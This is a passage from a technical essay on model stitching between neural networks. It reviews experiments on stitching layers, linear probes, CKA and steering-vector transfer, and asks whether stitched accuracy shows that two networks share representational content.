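The outcome also depends on how one fits S. Suppose receiver B's own early layers are a copy of H. Direct matching would then produce the identity map, which fits perfectly, and B would keep sorting by shape. Task-loss matching with colour labels would instead produce the reflection, or another S with the same effect.

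One such alternative is S(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂, 1), which has rank one. It sends both red pictures to (1.5, 1) and both blue ones to (0.5, 1), so receiver B again splits them by colour. But a square and a circle of the same colour now produce identical outputs, so no receiver could tell them apart. The two joined networks are equally accurate on colour, but only the earlier one passes shape on to B's later layers.

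### A receiver with only one layer left

Suppose that T_B is a single linear readout, which gives the score w·z + b and chooses a class by its sign. To produce any linear boundary v·a + d = 0 in the sender's space, one can set

M = wvᵀ / ‖w‖² and c = (d − b)w / ‖w‖²

and the joined network's score becomes

w·(Ma + c) + b = v·a + d

An affine map followed by a linear readout is still linear, so the joined network can draw exactly the boundaries that a linear probe on H_A can draw. Stitching at this depth therefore tests no more than a linear probe does. The receiver's weights don't affect which boundaries are possible, so a readout with random weights would work equally well, as long as they aren't all zero.

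With several classes, the readout has a weight table W with one row per class. Setting M = W⁺V and c = W⁺(d − b) gives the scores Va + d if the rows of W are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as classes. A language model usually has many more tokens than units in its last layer, so S can reproduce only some of the possible probes there. Many image classifiers average the activations over all grid positions just before their linear output. A 1×1 convolution inserted before the averaging has the same limit, because applying the same affine map at every position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then applying the map.

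The test is stricter when the receiver is deeper, because its decision boundaries are nonlinear and fixed, and a single S has to place the points of every class correctly relative to all of them. This matters most after an early cut, where a linear probe does badly because no flat boundary separates the classes yet. If the joined network does well there, the receiver's frozen layers must have separated the classes, which they could do only because S mapped the points into a form they could process. Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching to probes for early layers partly for this reason.

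But depth doesn't remove the problem altogether. If a flat boundary already separates cats from dogs in the sender's space, S can flatten the sender's points onto a line between a point in the receiver's cat region and a point in its dog region, with the cats near the first and the dogs near the second. The receiver will then classify them correctly no matter how many layers it has. High stitched accuracy can therefore be misleading, especially after a late cut.

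### Different training data and different objectives

Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether two networks capture the same visual information. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other. They noted that such a map always exists if the first representation is invertible, so equivalence is informative only if the map is simple.

Their receiver was AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier that got 43% of the validation images wrong on its own. One sender had also trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture. They fitted S on ImageNet images with the task loss. These are the joined networks' errors in per cent:

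| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

When the identity map replaced S, the error was above 99%, so S was necessary. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to its task. At the fifth layer, the error rose by 22 points with the Places sender and 7 with the ImageNet sender, so roughly 15 points are associated with the difference in training data. Yosinski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained new later layers, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi used later layers that were already trained.

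The results for the first layers are weaker evidence than they appear. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained receiver and found that the penalty was low at the earliest cut and high at later ones, so an early layer may pass the test even if it has learned nothing. They also show that the usual transplant can be worse than stitching at detecting untrained layers. When they froze the early layers of a random 164-layer network and trained new layers on top, the accuracy did not necessarily show whether the early layers were random or trained.

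Most of their experiments use the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of networks from different starting weights in six architectures, including a vision transformer, and stitched each pair at many depths. The penalty never exceeded about 3 points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

They then tried senders trained without labels. On ImageNet, they joined networks from three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, to a supervised network with the same 50-layer architecture. The penalty was at most about 5 points at any cut. Evidently, training without labels can produce early layers that a supervised network's later layers can use after one linear adjustment.

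For a SimCLR network on CIFAR-10, they also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Rotation and overall scaling don't affect CKA, but stretching along one direction does. The score ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. On an account like O'Brien and Opie's, in which distances determine content, a score of 0.35 suggests that the two networks represent the photographs quite differently. The stitching penalty stayed low anyway because S can shrink the directions that the receiver doesn't use.

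In the experiment closest to the puzzle about content, Bansal and colleagues trained a sender only to distinguish animals from objects, then stitched it to a receiver that sorted all ten classes. The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as those of an ordinary ten-class network. The sender's output had never distinguished cats from dogs, so if outputs fix content, its early layers had no content specific to either. Yet a receiver that did distinguish cats from dogs could use those layers. The same was true of senders trained with 10% or 50% random labels, but not of one trained with only random labels.

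Better early layers can also improve a weaker receiver. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images made a receiver trained on 10,000 more accurate than it was with its own. Layers from a network trained on 5,000 made it less accurate, mostly at cuts in the middle. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. Layers trained for 160 epochs (passes through the data) improved a receiver stopped after 80.

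The receiver's boundaries were fitted to its own, less well-sorted points, and S can only shift, tilt and stretch those boundaries. They still separated the better sender's points more accurately. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that more training leads to better versions of the same representations. They point out that a network trained on a small dataset might instead have learned to use only the sky and horizontal lines, and one trained on a large dataset only eyes and ears. Their evidence makes that unlikely for these networks, but an improvement in the receiver's accuracy doesn't identify which representations the two networks share.

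### How the two ways of fitting compare

Csiszárik and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks from different starting weights and joined them by direct matching and by task-loss matching. They measured relative accuracy, which is the joined network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. With task-loss matching, a 20-layer network scored close to 100% at nearly every cut, and its lowest score was 80%, after the first convolutional layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many cuts but failed badly at several others. Wider networks were easier to join.

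Direct matching penalizes errors of the same size equally, even though their effects on the receiver's output can differ. A small error may push a point across a decision boundary, while a larger one in another direction may have no effect. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares solution and then trained the fitted layer on the task loss, the joined network performed better, but its activations moved further from the receiver's own. Lenc and Vedaldi had similarly found that, for flipped images, the map with the smaller reconstruction error gave worse classifications from the third layer on.

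The least-squares solution is still a useful starting point for task-loss training, which worked consistently from there but sometimes got stuck with a poor S when it started from random weights. Restricting S to a rank of 4, 8 or 16 increased the task loss's advantage over least squares, which suggests that the directions in which activations vary most aren't always those the receiver uses most.

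In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself. They started S as the identity and trained it to lower the CKA score while keeping the network accurate. The score fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. By comparison, when they stitched separately trained networks together, the average score between the sender's and receiver's activations was about 0.9. So the distances in a layer can change considerably while the network's decisions stay nearly the same, and measuring one gives poor evidence about the other.

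They also joined networks with different tasks. The receiver was Inception V1, trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each face. With a sender trained on ImageNet, task-loss matching gave a relative accuracy of 97% or higher at every cut, and direct matching gave between 93% and 98%. But always giving the more common answer to each question already scores 87.6% on this scale. The table below corrects for that by giving the share of the receiver's advantage over such guessing that the joined network kept, in per cent:

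| Cut after block | CelebA sender, direct | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct | ImageNet sender, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (early) | 96 | 99 | 82 | 98 |
| 4d | 90 | 99 | 47 | 87 |
| 5b (last) | 99 | 101 | 64 | 76 |

At the last block, changing the sender's task lost about a quarter of what the receiver had learned, compared with 3% before correction. After block 5b, Inception V1 only averages over positions and applies a linear output, so the last row tests little more than a linear probe on the sender would. The result for block 4d is more informative about the receiver. The choice of fitting method also matters most at that block, where direct matching kept 47% and task-loss matching kept 87%, although the sender and receiver were the same.

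Zero-shot stitching through relative representations needs no fitted S. Both networks process the same reference inputs, called anchors, and each new input becomes a list of the cosine similarities between its activation and those of the anchors. Rotating or rescaling the whole activation space doesn't change these similarities, so separately trained networks can produce nearly the same lists. The receiver must be trained on such lists from the start. If it then works with a new sender, that is evidence about relations between points, because the lists contain no other information.

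### Stitching vision foundation models

All these networks were fairly small, and most pairs had trained on the same or similar data. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision foundation models, which are large image encoders that engineers reuse for many tasks. The experiments mainly used DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Each has 24 layers. The main task was to classify satellite photographs into 62 categories, such as ports and hospitals. Neither model has outputs for these categories, so Mai and colleagues added a new linear classifier on top. The final decision regions were therefore new, but the receiver's layers below the classifier stayed frozen.

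Their default S was also less restricted than an affine map, because it was a two-layer network with a ReLU and could bend the receiver's boundaries.

Both standard ways of fitting S had problems. With direct matching, the mismatch was tiny at the cut but grew as the activations passed through the receiver's frozen layers, especially after early cuts. A DINOv2 sender joined to SigLIP2 this way scored between 45% and 51%, depending on the cut, compared with 53.5% for SigLIP2 alone with a linear classifier. Task-loss matching did well after late cuts but reached only 25.1% when the cut came after layer 2. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal has to pass back through too many frozen layers before it reaches S.

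Their solution has two stages. They first fit S so that the joined model's final features match those the receiver normally gives for the same image, which needs no labels. Then they continue with the task loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both directions:

| How they fitted S | DINOv2 to SigLIP2, layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | SigLIP2 to DINOv2, layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
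| Task loss only | 25.1 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 38.7 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Direct matching at the cut, then task loss | 33.1 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 35.8 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| Matching of final features, then task loss | 51.7 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

At layer 2, the same sender, receiver and type of S gave either 25.1% or 51.7%, depending only on how S was trained. A failed stitch is therefore weak evidence that two networks are incompatible, because the experimenter may not have found the right S. The form of S also mattered. With a linear S, DINOv2 joined to SigLIP2 at layer 2 reached only 26.1%, so a linear map doesn't seem to be enough to connect whatever the two models share at that depth.

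Most of the improvement over the original models came from S learning about satellite photographs. Mai and colleagues show this by stitching each model to itself with the same kind of S, which raised DINOv2 from 46.7% to 69.9% at layer 22. The mixed models scored only about 2 points higher than that, a difference of some 30 to 40 of the 1,612 test images. At layer 14, the mixed models beat the better self-stitched model by 6.0 and 7.6 points, which is more convincing evidence that the models' strengths complement each other. On a test of aircraft types, though, SigLIP2 joined to DINOv2 at layer 22 scored 91.0%, slightly below the 91.2% for DINOv2 stitched to itself.

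A better sender improved a weaker receiver in these larger models too. CLIP, an older model trained on images with captions, scored 60.7% when stitched to itself at layer 22 and 71.9% with DINOv2's early layers. CLIP's early layers reduced DINOv2's score from 69.9% to 64.0%.

Mai and colleagues also fitted S on 1.1 million unlabeled general images, using none of the satellite photographs, and trained only the final classifier on the satellite task. DINOv2 joined to SigLIP2 at layer 22 then scored 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when they fitted S in the same way on the satellite photographs. S evidently captured a correspondence between the two models that didn't depend on the satellite task, but joining them at layer 22 tests this with only the last two of SigLIP2's 24 layers.

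## When a stitched network works although the content differs

Experiments have produced stitched networks with a small stitching penalty even though the sender represents something different from the receiver, or nothing at all. Researchers often take a small penalty to mean that the sender and receiver capture similar information. Before these experiments, Bansal and colleagues had expected networks with very different internal representations to fail the stitching test.

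### Joining late layers to early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every combination of depths, not only cuts at the same depth in both networks. They trained 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, each to more than 90% accuracy. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of the sender to every block of the receiver.

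They expected each sender layer to work with one or two receiver layers at about its own depth. Instead, it worked with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. If i is the sender's layer, j the receiver's, and I and J are the lengths of the two networks, the condition was roughly

j / J ≤ i / I

and accuracy for these combinations was near 90%. A sender's last block, which has nearly settled the class, could therefore stand in for a receiver's first block, which normally passes on fine visual detail. Joining an early sender layer to a late receiver layer worked much less well. Networks with random weights mostly did badly, so S wasn't simply learning the task by itself.

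One explanation is that late layers still hold all the detail that the receiver's early layers expect. Another is that S produces activations unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right class. Hernandez and colleagues tried to decide between these by fitting a second S to match the receiver's own activations directly, then comparing the outputs of the two. The S trained on the task usually gave activations further from the receiver's own, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, and they left the matter open. The directly matched S also never reached high accuracy, even with 30 epochs of training to the other's four. This counts somewhat against the first explanation, because an S that could rebuild the receiver's usual activations should have done well.

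### Activations the receiver never normally has

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for substitutes. They trained ten residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and began with a check that any measure of similarity ought to pass. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks with the same architecture, it should be the layer at the same position. The table gives the share of layers for which each method picked the right partner, in per cent:

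| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Two networks, residual | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Remaining distance after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

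Task-loss matching started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is joined to itself, but training moved it elsewhere. Ties may explain part of the failure, since chance decides which combination scores highest when many come close to the receiver's full accuracy. Even so, a measure on which so many layers tie can't show which ones correspond. Direct matching did better, though between two transformers its accuracy was barely more useful than guessing.

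Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether S's output looked like anything the receiver normally handles. For each receiver layer they trained a detector, a separate classifier that takes that layer's activations as input. From its class scores z₁, z₂ and so on, they computed an energy:

energy = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

They trained the detector to give low energy to activations from CIFAR-like images and high energy to those from unrelated images. Then they measured how well the energy separated S's output from the receiver's own activations, using the AUROC, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

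With task-loss matching, most combinations of layers scored close to 1, including many in which S joined a transformer layer to its counterpart. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, whenever the joined network was accurate, the detector could not tell the two apart.

So even an affine S can move activations to places where the receiver's own activations never fall and still get the right class, because Azhar's decision regions contain a lot of empty space. On Azhar's account these activations are in the right vehicle, but on Shea's they may belong to none of the receiver's original clusters.

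### Colours classified as digits, and noise as photographs

The networks in both of those studies had at least learned the same task. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) controlled what each network could learn. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* extends an argument from a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024).

One experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that a network could sort the pictures by either cue. The receiver had trained on digits with random backgrounds, so colour was useless to it. One sender had trained on patches of colour with no digits. On pictures where colour and digit agreed, the receiver alone got 97.8% right. With that sender's earliest layers, it got 99.9%.

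The colour network might still have passed on the shapes, even though its task didn't require them. Smith and colleagues therefore took a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested S only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The joined network output "0" for red, "1" for green and so on. It was 100% accurate at every cut, while the receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%.

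Next they removed the sender. For each of ten classes they drew one random vector of the right size, made 6,000 noisy copies of it, and fitted S so that the receiver would give each cluster its assigned digit. This worked too. They repeated it with 1,000 noise clusters and a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, and also joined several real networks of that size. The table gives accuracy in per cent at six successive cuts, the last one just before the output layer:

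| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clusters to ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network to birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet network to stylised-image network | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised-image network to ImageNet network | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

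The birdsong network sorts images of recorded sound into ten kinds of bird. For that row, S trained on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Stylised images have misleading textures, so a network trained on them has to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the receiver's higher accuracy on ordinary photographs.

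The noise result is the most damaging, because it holds from the third cut on, with much of the receiver still in place. The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds, because the joined network beats the baseline only at the last cut, where stitching tests no more than a linear probe on the sender would. The last row shows that some networks stitch poorly at every cut. Each of these results comes from a single run, and Smith and colleagues did not tune the training of S.

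They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of 0 had to be classified as "1". The stitching worked at later cuts but lost some accuracy at early ones. H and T were unchanged, and only S differed.

These experiments also weaken the inference that a sender has better representations than the receiver if it improves the receiver. The colour network's early layers improved the digit network, but the digit network's early layers also raised the colour network's accuracy on the same pictures, from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that inference, each network would have better representations than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, presumably because S learned to use the colours.

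### Why separate clusters are enough

The trick of mapping cats and dogs close to two chosen points in the receiver's space also works for more than two classes. Let c₁ to c_K be the centres of the sender's clusters, and let t₁ to t_K be any points that the receiver puts in classes 1 to K. An affine S with

S(cₖ) = tₖ for every k

exists whenever the K − 1 differences c₂ − c₁, c₃ − c₁ and so on are linearly independent. Ten random vectors practically always meet this condition if the layer has at least nine units. If every point in a cluster is within a distance r of its centre, S sends it to within ‖M‖r of tₖ, where M is the matrix in S and ‖M‖ is the most that M stretches any direction. The receiver classifies the whole cluster correctly if its region for class k contains everything within that distance of tₖ.

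This argument does not depend on what the clusters stand for. It may also explain why Hernandez and colleagues could join late layers to early ones but not the reverse, since classes are usually well separated in late layers and still mixed in early ones. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than a full affine map, which may be part of the reason noise failed at the first two ImageNet cuts, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

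If stitching depends on how well the clusters are separated, wider clusters should be harder to stitch. Smith and colleagues tested this with a digit receiver that is 98% accurate by itself, raising the noise radius from their usual 0.1. The joined network was 99.7% accurate at a radius of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9, and 96.0% at 1.0. Accuracy fell as predicted, but only slightly, probably because even very noisy clusters are easy to separate in a space with thousands of dimensions.

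Untrained networks can also keep classes apart. Linear probes on an untrained 18-layer network identified plain colours perfectly at every depth, and identified digits with 98% accuracy at the first cut and 83% at the last. In one test, stitching an untrained sender of this kind to a digit receiver gave 100% accuracy on colour patches at every cut. Smith and colleagues conclude that S and the receiver together amount to "a complex but fixed probe" of whatever comes before them. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) similarly treats stitching as a test of compatibility for a task, and does not take success to show that two representations contain the same information.

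### Training S on inputs that the sender confuses

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and change how S is trained. One of their methods, functional latent alignment, dates from 2025. It fits S so that the receiver's activations resemble its usual ones for the same input, both at the cut and at later layers up to the one before the output. The error at layer l is

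‖bₗ − aₗ‖ / ‖aₗ‖

where aₗ is the receiver's usual activation and bₗ its activation in the joined network, and the method minimises the average over layers. This penalises an S that reaches the right class by an unusual route.

Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class, then stitched it to a receiver trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. When the networks were joined at late layers, they still scored as highly similar, whether the stitching layer was trained by latent alignment, direct matching or task loss.

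Their other method, invariance-aware stitching, also accounts for what the sender ignores. For each training picture x, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's activation at the cut nearly matches its activation for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x to a person. They then train S on these pictures, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary pictures.

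If the two networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and S learns the usual correspondence. But suppose the sender records only colour and the receiver sorts by shape. The x′ for a red square might then be a red smear, and the receiver's response to a smear teaches S nothing about squares. (Training on x′ with the original labels doesn't help, because the labels contain no information about how the receiver responds.)

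They measured success by comparing the receiver's usual class probabilities, p, with those of the joined network, q:

agreement = p·q / max(p·p, q·q)

If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.6, 0.4), both networks choose the same class, but the agreement is only 0.71.

Athanasiadis and colleagues joined four senders to one CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network trained with SimCLR, and the network that relied on pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at late cuts for all four. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell more steeply for each sender than for the one listed before it, and soon dropped to chance for the pixel network.

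In another test, they trained S on pictures with pixels that indicated the class, a cue neither network had seen in training, and then swapped the pixels between classes. With ordinary stitching, agreement fell after the swap, which shows that S itself had learned the cue. With the new method, the drop was often close to zero. The results were similar for other architectures, including two vision transformers, but on the transformers an S trained to match the receiver's output still used the cue to some extent. On the larger transformer, an S trained this way also failed to recover the identity map when the sender and receiver were the same network.

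None of these tests used a noise sender. Invariance-aware stitching can't run on pure noise, because there is no input picture to alter and no receiver response to match. That doesn't show the method would detect a sender that behaves like noise. One could build such a sender by taking a trained classifier and replacing each class it outputs with a fixed random vector. Direct matching would map each vector to the receiver's average activation for that class. At a late cut, where the receiver's points for one class lie close together, the match would be good, and latent alignment would probably accept it too. Invariance-aware stitching would reject this sender only to the extent that the classifier and the receiver disagreed about the altered pictures.

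### Whether the receiver's use fixes the content

Someone who holds that later use determines content could deny that any of these results are false positives. Once S connects the colour network to the digit receiver, the cluster for red leads to the output "0". On this view, the cluster therefore represents 0, and the joined network works because its vehicles now have the contents that the receiver needs.

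The noise clusters make this hard to accept, because they come from a random number generator and correlate only with the class numbers that Smith and colleagues assigned to them. If use alone were sufficient, one of the 1,000 clusters would represent goldfish even though no goldfish or picture of one played any part in producing it. Most use-based accounts avoid this result because they also require information, as Harding's does. Their proponents can say that the noise represents nothing, but then they have to admit that a joined network can be 100% accurate without any content at the cut.

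Colour patches are harder to dismiss because the red cluster carries information about red, and the receiver's output depends on that cluster. If the cluster represents red, the receiver is accurate even though the activations it receives no longer represent digits. If the cluster represents 0, the network misrepresents every red patch while scoring 100%.

A defender could accept that content changes with S. In the experiment with shifted labels, the activations that represented 0 would then represent 1, even though H and T haven't changed. This position is consistent, but it means that fitting S creates the content, so the joined network's success is no evidence that the sender's content survived. Separate clusters can also explain why S was easy to fit, while content that appears only after fitting cannot.

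### What to ask for

Anyone who has to judge a claim that content survived stitching should ask for six checks:

1. *Layer correspondence.* Stitch each sender layer to every receiver layer, and see whether the best partner is at the expected depth. Stitch the receiver to itself as well, to find out what a good score is at each cut. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), which stitches classifiers of particle jets, networks joined to themselves kept between 29% and 99% of their performance, depending on depth.

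2. *A noise sender.* Replace H with one random vector per class plus some noise, and fit S in the same way. If this does as well as the real sender, accuracy at that cut is not evidence about content. An untrained sender is a useful addition but may be too easy to beat, because it may not separate the classes as well.

3. *A detector on S's output.* Measure how easily one can tell S's output from the receiver's own activations for the same inputs. A score near 1 means that the receiver is working outside its normal range. A score near 0.5 is reassuring at early cuts, but at late ones an S that sends every class to its average activation could achieve it too.

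4. *The capacity of S.* *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that similarity under stitching is relative to the kinds of map one allows, so a score means little unless one knows what S could do. Limiting S doesn't always expose a mismatch, however. When Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in S, a colour network joined to a digit network did better than the colour network joined to itself at four of six cuts. If both networks started from the same weights, one can leave S out entirely. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with language models before and after fine-tuning, and the combined models still wrote fluent text.

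5. *A linear probe on the sender.* The joined network should clearly beat the probe. Otherwise the receiver may have contributed nothing.

6. *Inputs on which two cues disagree.* Fit S on ordinary data, then test it without refitting on, for example, a 3 on the background colour that used to go with 7. If the answer is "7", S is passing colour to layers that used to receive shape. If it is "3", information about shape has at least reached the receiver, although one would have to intervene on that feature inside the network to find out how the receiver uses it.

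## Testing whether one particular content survived

A network can lose one content with little change in accuracy, because accuracy averages over many contents. Suppose the mycologist's classifier uses the ring on the stem to tell apart two species that make up 1% of her test photographs. If a transplant destroys all information about rings, the network can still guess between the two species, so accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. If cap colour also separates them, accuracy may not fall at all.

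Researchers have found losses of this kind. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports that fine-tuning a whole model usually makes it much worse at recognising concepts outside the new task, which accuracy on the new task would not reveal. Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per direction. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that when engineers round a model's weights to save memory, perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text overall, can miss damage to individual SAE features.

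### The intervention test

A stricter test follows one content through the move and then changes it:

1. Find the content in the sender. This often gives a direction d, which is the average activation for inputs with some property minus the average for inputs without it. One can also use an SAE feature.
2. Add d to the sender's activations and check that its behaviour changes as the content predicts. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector.
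3. Carry d to the receiver. If S(a) = Ma + c, then S(a + d) = S(a) + Md, so the vector to add there is Md. A fine-tuned network needs no S, so one can try d unchanged.
4. Add the carried vector in the receiver and check for the same change in behaviour, without much change in anything else.
5. Repeat this with a random vector of the same length, with the vector for a different content, and with a vector for the same content found afresh in the receiver.

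The random vector shows whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. The wrong-content vector shows whether the effect is specific to the content, and the receiver's own vector shows roughly how large the effect could have been.

In the example with coloured shapes, the average for red minus the average for blue is (0.5, 0.5), and square minus circle is (0.3, −0.3). The stitching layer S(h₁, h₂) = (h₁, 1 − h₂) turns these into (0.5, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.3). After S, the blue square is at (0.4, 0.9). Adding the colour vector moves it to (0.9, 0.4), where the red square normally is, and receiver B's output changes. Adding the shape vector to the blue circle moves it from (0.1, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.9), and the output stays the same. So both contents survived S, but only colour affects the output. The rank-one stitching layer, which merges squares and circles of the same colour, would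 turn the shape vector into (0, 0).

Adding a vector can push activations to values they never normally take. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes interchange interventions, which instead set part of a network to the value it would have for a different input. For "The keys to the cabinet", one could also run "The key to the cabinet" and copy over only the component for singular or plural. The model should then give "is" a higher probability than "are" and otherwise continue much as before. Both interventions test what Harding calls use, while a probe tests only information.

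### Directions carried between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models in the same family: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Residual streams are the running sums that transformers pass from layer to layer. They trained the maps by matching activations directly on ordinary web text, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original.

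They then carried steering vectors for 20 languages between the Gemma models. Each vector was the average activation for text in that language minus the average for its English counterpart. They set the activations' component along the vector to its usual value for that language and gave the model 163 prompts that did not ask for it. Without steering, at most 1% of the replies were in the target language. The table gives the percentage with steering for some of the languages:

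| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The German result is about as good as one could hope for, and it is specific, since a random perturbation would be unlikely to make a model answer in German. For French, the carried vector did far better than the 9B model's own, so the receiving model's own vector isn't always an upper limit on how well a carried vector can do.

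Of the 20 vectors transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model, six produced the target language in more than half of the replies, and eleven did so in 1% or less. For five of those eleven, the 9B model's own vector had also failed. The other six (Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Bulgarian, Estonian and Finnish) are clear failures of transfer, because the 9B model's own vectors for those languages worked in 17% to 55% of replies.

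Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on that same text, which may have contained too few examples of Czech to fit it well. They suspect a similar cause for their weaker results with vectors for following formatting instructions, because the web text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the receiver lacks the content.

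Probes also transferred between the Pythia models. A probe trained on the 70M model was tested on the 160M model's activations after they were mapped into the smaller model's activation space. It was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features mostly beat probes that used random features, but they did badly at identifying code and languages. Retraining them on the same features fixed this.

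Whole SAEs transferred less well. In the Gemma pair, the SAE failed to reconstruct 21% of the variance in the small model and 42% in the large one, partly because a dictionary from a narrower model can't represent every direction in a wider one.

To see which features transferred, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their subject matter. They called an SAE feature structural if it was active for every version (for example, a feature for the last comma in a list) and semantic otherwise. Structural features usually influenced the next token similarly in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. This comparison is only correlational, but they also intervened on one feature that makes a later attention head inactive. The feature still had this effect in the larger model,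 but it also unexpectedly made attention more active there.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred directions related to harmful tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program for a harmful purpose, between models. The pairs were Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, Ministral-3-8B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. *PRISM* cites *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) as showing that learned maps can carry safety-related interventions from smaller models to larger ones.

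Bonás and colleagues fitted each map on harmless inputs only, so it could not learn which requests were harmful, whereas the stitching layers in Smith and colleagues' experiments could learn the task. They report that the directions transferred successfully, and they measured whether the models could still use tools for legitimate requests. However, they tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each receiver. In Llama-3.1-70B they intervened at the second-to-last of 80 layers, so that result shows little about how the receiver processes the content. The Ministral pair is a better test because about half of the receiver's layers came after the intervention.

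### A failed transfer between Pythia models

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer the whole internal state of Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while the smaller model worked on questions that required combining several facts from a short text. They fitted a linear map between layers about two-thirds of the way through each model. The fit was very good by the usual measures. After activations were scaled to a standard length, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to Pythia-410M's own and explained 88% of their variance.

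Then they inserted the translated activations and counted how many of the receiver's responses to 396 questions contained the right answer:

| What they inserted | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 |
| The receiver's own activations, in place of themselves | 8.8 |
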